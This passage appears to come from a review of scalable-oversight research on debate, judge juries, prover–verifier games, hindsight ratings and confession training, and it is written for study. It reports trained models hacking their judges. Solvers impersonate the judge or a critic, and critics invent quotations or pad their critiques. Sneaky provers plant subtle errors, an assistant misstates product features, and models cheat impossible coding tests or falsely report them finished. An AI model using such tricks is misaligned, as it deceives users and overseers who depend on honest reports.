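Discussion could make model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them a false view, and required the panel to agree. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion. Copies in the minority gave way to the majority 54 percent of the time, and having the right answer did not make them less likely to do so. On panels that did not have to agree, minority judges abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

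Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved their accuracy from 58 to 64 percent during discussion. The judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the backgrounds from that of the mix of models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues asked one model judge for several verdicts and took the majority, which raised accuracy by about four points after debates but slightly lowered it after consultancies, where the judge mostly repeated the same mistake.

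### Winning through presentation

A debater might also win through tricks of presentation that have nothing to do with the facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four tactics:

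- anchoring, which fixes the judge's attention on information presented early
- logical fallacies, such as misrepresenting the opponent's position
- professional-sounding jargon
- extra length

Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story. Overall, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

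An effect of that size could matter for training. If an honest debater would normally win 55 percent of debates, an 8.6-point shift towards a lying opponent would reduce that to about 46 percent, and training would start to reward lying. However, an honest debater could use the same tactics, and the experiment did not include debates in which both sides used them.

The result probably overstates how well such tactics work in general, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. They also told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would discover them in training.

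The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may partly reflect which two stories were easier. The two figures average 52 percent, so these judges were not much better than guessing overall.

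Of the participants who answered the later questions, only 30 percent correctly identified the side with the manipulated arguments. Of those who did, 48 percent had chosen that side, compared with 63 percent of the others. Among people who explained their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. This difference may only reflect that more careful people noticed the evidence, but it would be easy to test whether asking judges to look for it helps.

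### Letting the models agree

If judges are bad at choosing between clever opponents, perhaps the models should resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. Each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, instead of defending its answer to the end. It then either kept its answer or adopted the other model's. The exchange ended when the models agreed or after five turns.

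On difficult academic questions, two weak judge models averaged 19.6 percent without help, 49.2 percent with debate and 62.1 percent with the cooperative method. In a separate comparison, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with the cooperative method than with debate, but two groups of stronger judges scored about 3 to 4 points higher with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to follow an agreed answer.

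When the two models agreed, the weak judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Almost all of the accuracy therefore comes from the models, and if they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge is very unlikely to notice. The method assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the truth. It would be risky with models that approval training had made persuasive, because one might persuade the other and the judge would see only their agreement.

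A simpler alternative is to use the better model's answer without any discussion. The better model in each pair was right 64.6 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the judge was after the cooperative method. Discussion helped one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose judges scored 67.6 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for the better model alone. It did not help the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

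### Is beating consultancy enough?

Consultants defend the wrong answer half of the time, which no useful assistant does. This matters less for studying training incentives, because t − f, the difference between the rates at which judges accept right and wrong answers, does not depend on how often the adviser is right. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers from human consultants. Their overall accuracy was 74 percent, so they must have accepted about 88 percent of the right ones, which makes t − f about 0.48. In the debates, judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time and the wrong one 16 percent, a difference of 0.68. An adviser therefore had more to gain from being right when it faced an opponent.

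However, a model forced to defend an answer it would never give may not argue as it would for its own mistake. It may argue badly, as GPT-4 did, or deceive more deliberately than an ordinary assistant would. Open consultancy avoids this by letting the model choose its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested this version and found that judges followed the model's choice less often when an opponent argued against it. Debate would then be less likely to reinforce the model's own errors.

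Another weakness is that an ordinary consultancy gives the judge only one side. In double consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, but the two advisers never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, with trained debaters, judges were right 82.5 percent of the time with debate and 82.2 percent with double consultancy on easier questions. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7 percent for debate and 62.0 percent for double consultancy. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, double consultancy averaged 57.0 percent, well ahead of debate. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides, rather than from the advisers responding to each other.

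An operator's obvious alternative to debate is to accept the assistant's answer. Suppose the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and the manager judges debates about its answers with 84 percent accuracy. A manager who follows every verdict will be right only 84 percent of the time, which is worse than always accepting the assistant's answer. But when the assistant wins the debate, its answer will be right about 98 percent of the time. When it loses, its answer will still be right about 63 percent of the time, because it was so likely to be right to begin with. The manager should therefore treat a lost debate as a reason to consult a corrosion chemist, not to switch to Plan B.

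## Training models through debate

A developer who uses debate results as a training reward runs many thousands of debates and adjusts the models after each batch. A judge who does well against untrained debaters may do badly against debaters that have had thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses.

Suppose the judge falls for a certain trick, and one answer in a thousand contains it. A test with 200 answers will probably miss the trick. But if each training update raises the trick's odds by 5 percent, it will appear in 12 percent of answers after 100 updates and in 95 percent after 200. Researchers call this judge hacking. The trained model exploits systematic errors in its judge, so its reward rises while its answers get no better.

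Debate might prevent judge hacking because the opponent is learning too, and it gets more reward if it points out tricks the other model uses. But the opponent can also hack the judge by finding ways to make good answers look bad.

### Training on assigned answers

A 2023 attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They had a model debate copies of itself about the hidden stories used in earlier experiments, then trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred output in each of many pairs. Judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate after debates between the trained models. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers said debate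 was the only format in which stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

This experiment randomly assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve how the models argued but not which answers they chose. A developer who wants a better adviser needs to know whether training improves the answers, and testing that requires letting the model choose its own.

### A solver and a critic

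Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They used one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a hard mathematics problem, similar to those in the AIME, and the critic read a solution and wrote a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

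The judge, which stayed the same throughout training, could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The experiment compared debate with ordinary approval training, in which the judge saw only the solution. It also included a model trained directly on the correct answers, to estimate the best achievable result.

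| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate added 2.1 points and training on the correct answers added 4.7, so Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap. The 45 percent estimate is uncertain because the 77.3 percent comes from a single training run. They also calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

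Keeping accuracy near its peak probably matters more than the extra two points. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and the rising reward would be a reason to keep training. Training for too long did much less harm with debate.

### Measuring the judge

To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They chose it over the share of correct verdicts, which can make a judge who accepts everything look good. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

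The MCC is closely related to t − f, the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the judge accepts, then

MCC = (t − f) × √(a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q)))

Suppose 70 answers in 100 are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 84 percent of the time, and the MCC is 0.61. If the solver then learns to argue so that the judge accepts all 70 right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the verdicts are still correct 73 percent of the time, but the MCC falls to 0.27.

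In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it saw only the solution. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

### What the models learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions that posed as remarks from the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its answers did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The solver also used authoritative language and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

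Another experiment suggests why a single trick can spread so widely. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Models trained on the correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while for models trained on the judge's verdicts, the reward carried over much better. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few problems could therefore work on many others.

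With a critic, the solver stopped showing most of these behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won it a vote or two but rarely a majority.

The critic's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, it often confirmed them. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it earned no reward when the judge accepted one. Instructions to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

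Incentives also overrode bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is reassuring about instructions, but the researchers call the test relatively mild. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one told to do so.

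### Why the critics needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critics wrote much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Liu and colleagues had told their debaters to use extra length, among other tactics, but these critics discovered it on their own.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising longer ones. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

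A word limit also restricts honest critics. A critic could tell the water utility's manager in 150 words that the phosphate dose comes from a study of much softer water, but it might need several pages to explain how acidity, temperature and the age of the pipes combine to make Plan A fail.

To keep the game stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate (how far each update changes the model) to a quarter of its usual value and used about half of each batch to train the critic rather than the solver. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak performance and used more compute.

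Several simpler changes also didn't work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Having the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the judge's verdicts then deteriorated quickly. Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not learn, gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. These changes made the judge unlikely to solve the problems by itself, so it had to rely on the debaters, which put it closer to the manager's position.

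The solver hacked the weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that rebuttal, training with the weakened judge brought the solver to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge.

However, the arguments got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals. The solver also used capitals and accusations in its rebuttals. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and the solutions improved. Such a debate would be much less useful to a person who had to act on it than it was for training.

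A further test suggests that finding errors was not the critic's main difficulty. The researchers trained the critic separately, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdicts, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

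### When critics deceive the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a similar game. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment. With a weak judge, it ended up between the accuracy from ordinary approval training and that from training on the correct answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, even those without errors. When the game gave it two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

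The answers could improve while the verdicts got worse because the solver's incentive to be right depends on t − f, not on how often the verdicts are correct. Suppose 90 percent of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The verdicts are correct 85 percent of the time. If a dishonest critic reduces these rates to 40 and 10 percent, the verdicts are correct only 45 percent of the time, but t − f is still 0.3, so the solver gains as much as before from being right.

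A developer who plans to use only the solver's answers might accept this. But the critic would be useless as an adviser because it would object equally strongly to Plan A and Plan B. The judge's verdicts would also be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### Choosing the best answer instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study debate training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. A weaker open model judged the results. The researchers imitated a more strongly trained solver by taking the solution the judge rated highest out of 20, and a stronger critic by taking the most damaging critique out of 10.

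On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this. On grid puzzles, choosing this way already raised accuracy by about 20 points. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Picking the most damaging critique barely improved accuracy. This is surprising because debate is supposed to work by making each side learn to beat the other. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the strongest one usually didn't. The critics may have helped mainly by giving the judge more information, with little need for the players to compete.

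One of the published examples shows that a critique can convince the judge despite containing an error. The solver had written a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. The judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right after a vague critique, but no chance after a critique with a specific counterexample. For that counterexample, the formula gives 6, and the critic put the true value at 4. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step from the middle of a three-point line to either end, then four more on average to reach the other end. The critic was right to reject the formula, but the judge didn't notice the mistake in the critic's calculation.

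The evidence on critics is limited because the main analysis used only 28 problems. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method may have put too little pressure on the solver for a better critic to matter.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard mathematics | Mathematics that the solver had largely mastered | Programs, grid puzzles and formal proofs |
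| Method | Training | Training | Choosing among ready-made answers |
| Length of critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens (over 500 words) | One to three paragraphs |
| Solver's accuracy | Higher peak, then steady | Rose | Usually rose with a critic |
| Judge's reliability | Stable with the standard judge | Fell sharply with the weak judge | Often improved by an ordinary critic |

In both training experiments, the critic received a higher reward for every rejection and could have the last word, so these features alone can't explain why the judge remained reliable in only one. Length is a plausible explanation, since the unrestricted critics at Google DeepMind also came to dominate the game. The judge's strength is another, because the same critics started bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge.

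The difficulty of the problems may also have mattered, because solutions to harder problems contain more real errors for a critic to report. If nearly all solutions are right, a critic can find few real errors and has to invent some to get any reward. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The disagreement over whether the critic needs training may come from a difference in method. Choosing the best of 20 answers can only find tricks that the solver already uses fairly often. Training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem, as it did with impersonation, and an untrained critic may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such universal tricks.

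Better theory may not remove these practical problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou train language models in the prover–estimator version of debate, which has stronger mathematical guarantees. They examine how its incentives can go wrong even when the rewards carefully follow the theory's assumptions.

### Is it the judge or the gap?

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Their experiment can't establish that the gap between the two is itself the cause, because weakening the judge also made it worse at judging.

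If a judge's usefulness depends on the gap between its ability and the assistant's, every improvement in the assistant requires a matching improvement in the judge. But a good enough judge might remain useful as assistants improve if only its own ability matters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing different solvers with different judges, without any critics. The solvers were small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were school mathematics. For the larger solver and judges from the same family, the results were:

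| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Solver's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |

The judges came to accept solutions much more readily, but none of the solvers became detectably better at mathematics. Rewarding the larger solver for correct answers did improve its score, by about 5 points. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were ordinary and fluent. In one that the largest judge accepted, the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41.

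Wang then compared pairs for which the two explanations make different predictions. A 3-billion-parameter judge is about six times the size of the smaller solver, and a 7-billion-parameter judge is about five times the size of the larger one. The 3-billion judge lost half of its ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 training steps, while the 7-billion judge took about 90. If the judge's size relative to the solver were decisive, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as many steps as the 7-billion judge.

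Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less thoroughly fooled (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30. Twelve pairings are too few to draw a firm statistical conclusion, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the solvers. The one smaller judge was almost completely fooled, but no sooner than a judge of the solver's own size. The smaller judge's result is hard to interpret because it came from a different model family.

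Other work gives the capability gap a larger role. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of that gap, and Wang cites the model to support the idea that oversight gets harder as the gap grows. Both factors could matter. Wang's results mostly concern judges at least as able as the solver, whereas scalable oversight is meant for less able judges.

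The judge's ability also seems to matter in debates between untrained models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain capability level.

Size is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Wang tested judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families. By the end of training, one had lost 37 percent of its initial ability to reject wrong answers and another had lost 85 percent. A blind test was inconclusive about whether measurements taken before training could predict such differences. A developer may therefore have to train against a judge, on problems with known answers, to find out how well it keeps rejecting wrong answers.

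### Juries

If every judge has weaknesses, a developer could use several judges with different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite the theoretical case for diverse juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata make in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). A dishonest debater can steer the argument towards a claim that the judge gets wrong, so the relevant measure is the jury's accuracy on the worst claim a debater can reach, rather than on an average one.

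Suppose a judge is wrong about 10 percent of claims, always the same ones, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 20 claims. There is an 88 percent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 20, which gives the debater an error to exploit. If three judges vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 2.8 percent of claims, and the chance of an exploitable error falls to 43 percent. With seven such judges, the chance falls to 5 percent. But if the judges all make the same errors, it stays at 88 percent no matter how many judges the developer adds.

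A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a jury. Averaging the verdicts of n equally reliable judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ removes only as much random error as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for copies of MiniMax models. Seven judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.35 at 0.7. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

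Mixing models can still help when the judges discuss a case. On the panels of identical copies that Carro and colleagues tested, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. On mixed panels of seven, they gave up wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time and right ones 11.1 percent. The debaters argued for assigned claims and had not been trained against the panels. Training would reward them for finding errors that most of the judges share, such as a mistake about corrosion that all the models had learned from the same textbooks.

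## Methods that rely less on the judge's opinion

Critics, debates and juries are meant to improve the judge's verdict, but none of them corrects a mistake that every judge shares. Some researchers therefore try to change what an adviser is rewarded for, so that it gains less from being believed.

### Training answers to be checkable

A model rewarded only for correct answers may write solutions that people can't follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did when judging solutions from less heavily trained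 versions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers' remedy was a prover–verifier game, an idea that others had tried on simple yes-or-no tasks in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges them:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
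2. The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers mix the new solutions, including the successful tricks, into the verifier's training material.
4. A fresh verifier trains on this mixture, and the game repeats.

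Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness), while no prover of the same kind could get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). Unlike approval training, this method uses known answers rather than the verifier's judgment to determine whether a solution is right, so the helpful prover gets no reward for a convincing error.

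Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes changed from obvious blunders to single, subtle errors. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, people could judge its solutions as easily as those from before training, although it was solving many more problems. This result, based on about 16,000 verdicts by 75 people, surprised the researchers, who had trained the prover to be clear to a small model, not to a person.

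Making the answers clearer reduced the gain in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The game improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for rewarding correct answers alone.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary approval training. With the early verifiers, this eventually pushed the prover's accuracy below 20 percent. Verifiers that had trained on such failures generally took longer to fool. A pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions, but this is weak evidence because the study was flawed and had ten participants.

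The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems.

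The method's main weakness is that it needs problems with known answers. The experiment also used only one set of fairly easy problems, which the human judges could probably have solved with more time, so it tested the effect of limited time rather than limited expertise. A developer could train an adviser on settled questions in water chemistry and hope that it would explain unsettled ones as clearly. Clearer explanations might help the manager find a wrong phosphate dose on page three, but they would not show where the lead pipes are.

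Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver first learns to get the right answer, however messy its reasoning. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0 percent for the solver, 56.9 percent for the translated solutions, and 22.3 percent for an ordinary prover–verifier game. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

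Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Separating the explanation from the reasoning that produced the answer is also risky. When the solver is wrong, the translator's job is to write up a wrong answer, and the error is caught only if the verifier notices it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a verifier may miss flaws or reject sound arguments on questions near the limit of its competence.

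### Judging advice by its consequences

A person who rates advice immediately after receiving it is partly guessing how things will turn out. Someone who rates a shopping assistant before the television arrives is guessing how good the television will be, and the assistant can improve that guess by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose waiting until the rater knows more:

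1. A user asks the assistant for advice and makes a decision.
2. A world model, which is a model that predicts events, simulates what happens next.
3. The rater sees the simulated outcome and then rates the advice.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings in the usual way.

Suppose Plan B is worth seven points to the water utility and Plan A is worth four, but a persuasive adviser can make the manager believe Plan A is worth nine. The adviser gets nine points for recommending Plan A if the rating is immediate but four if the rating is based on the outcome, in which case it would do better to recommend Plan B. With the outcome-based rating, the adviser's words affect its reward only through the manager's decision.

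Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses. In the shopping task, only the assistant could see a table of product features. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, this assistant said that two of the three models had it, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

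Language models played the customers and raters during training, but 200 people then took part in a test of the finished assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
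| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The real value was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings didn't separate good advice from bad. The benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a general set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

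A television's resolution is easy to look up, but the outcome of today's advice on lead would not be known until 2036, long after the assistant had gone out of use. Even then, the readings would cover only the chosen plan. If lead stayed low under Plan A, nobody would know whether it would have been lower under Plan B. A developer also can't ethically test bad plans to collect feedback, because the harm is irreversible.

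Simulating the outcomes of advice avoids the delay and harm of waiting for real ones, but the simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the assistant's own world model predicts the outcomes. The world model's input doesn't include the conversation, so the assistant can't make the predicted outcome look better by exaggerating. This is an advantage over immediate ratings. But if the simulation overrates a plan, training will still favour recommending it, and the assistant may give sincere reasons for it. The advantage disappears if the world model's input includes the assistant's arguments, because they could then sway its predictions as they could any other judge's.

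In the shopping task, the simulation only had to determine whether a product met the customer's needs. If a simulation could reliably predict whether the phosphate coating would last ten years, the manager would already have an answer. A developer could test such a simulation on old records, for example by giving it a town's data up to 2016 and comparing its forecasts with the lead readings since then. This would be useful evidence, although the next ten years may bring conditions that the records don't cover. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

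*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. It simulates how a model's advice might affect society and uses the projected consequences to improve the advice. The researchers report better results with the projections than without them, but they call their system a proof of concept, and its predictions are far harder to check than a television's resolution.

### Learning from easier questions

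A developer could instead train an adviser on questions that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced an experiment in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor:

1. The researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
2. The teacher answers new questions and makes some mistakes.
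3. A larger model, the student, trains on the teacher's answers.
4. The researchers compare the student with its teacher and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers.

They express the result as a share of the possible improvement:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

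Students usually outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a GPT-2-level teacher, if its training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. This is possible because a large model has already learned a lot in earlier training, so the teacher's answers only have to show it which task to do. As with human raters, the main danger is the teacher's systematic mistakes, because the student can learn them too.

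A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the teacher must generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Too much training on the teacher's answers makes the student copy the teacher's errors. For one class of problems, the paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Without those assumptions, a disagreement could also mean that the student is wrong.

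A weak supervisor may also do better by criticising answers than by supplying them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weak model wrote new critiques after each update, as the strong model's errors changed, and the strong model kept improving during training. The weak model did not have to solve or judge the whole problem.

All these experiments use questions with known answers, because the researchers need the answers to mark the student's work and to train the copy that sets the ceiling. Nobody can calculate the student's score or the ceiling for the lead question. Bowkis and colleagues discuss generalisation and scalable oversight as the two main ways to train AI agents for safety research that is hard to supervise. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. For the utility, the true task is to forecast lead levels under a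 new plan, and a proxy might be to predict last year's readings in towns that have already adopted such a plan.

An adviser could do well on this proxy by learning either how pipes corrode or what utilities usually report. Both would produce similar forecasts for the old readings but could produce very different ones for the new plan, so more tests on the old readings might never show which one the adviser had learned. Researchers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict this, or a better way to judge the adviser's forecasts for the new plan. Debate might be a better way to judge them, but it would again depend on a fallible judge.

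Some people expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve them at tasks that can't be checked, and models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably and that developers train models on those judgements. Models' success at writing is therefore poor evidence about tasks that people systematically misjudge.

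### Training models to report doubts and misconduct

A developer might hope that some habits, such as a model's honesty about its own work, will carry over from checkable tasks to those the judge cannot check. Models are not yet reliably honest about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29 percent of attempts.

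In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method called confessions. After a model answers, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated is not penalized for admitting it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often confessed to lies and omissions in its answers, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

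The confession method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. That is plausible when a model has tampered with a test, because the tampering leaves evidence and the model has a record of what it did. The assumption is less certain when the grader can't tell whether a confession is complete. An adviser that sincerely but wrongly believes Plan A will work also has nothing to confess, so confessions address misconduct better than they address honest mistakes.

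Honest mistakes call for a report of uncertainty instead. A developer can ask the model for the probability, p, that its answer is right, and reward it with

score = 1 − (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 60 percent of the time on a certain kind of question, reporting 60 percent earns an average of 0.76, while claiming certainty earns only 0.60. No other report does better than the true rate. Unlike approval training, this score gives the model no reason to present a guess as a fact.

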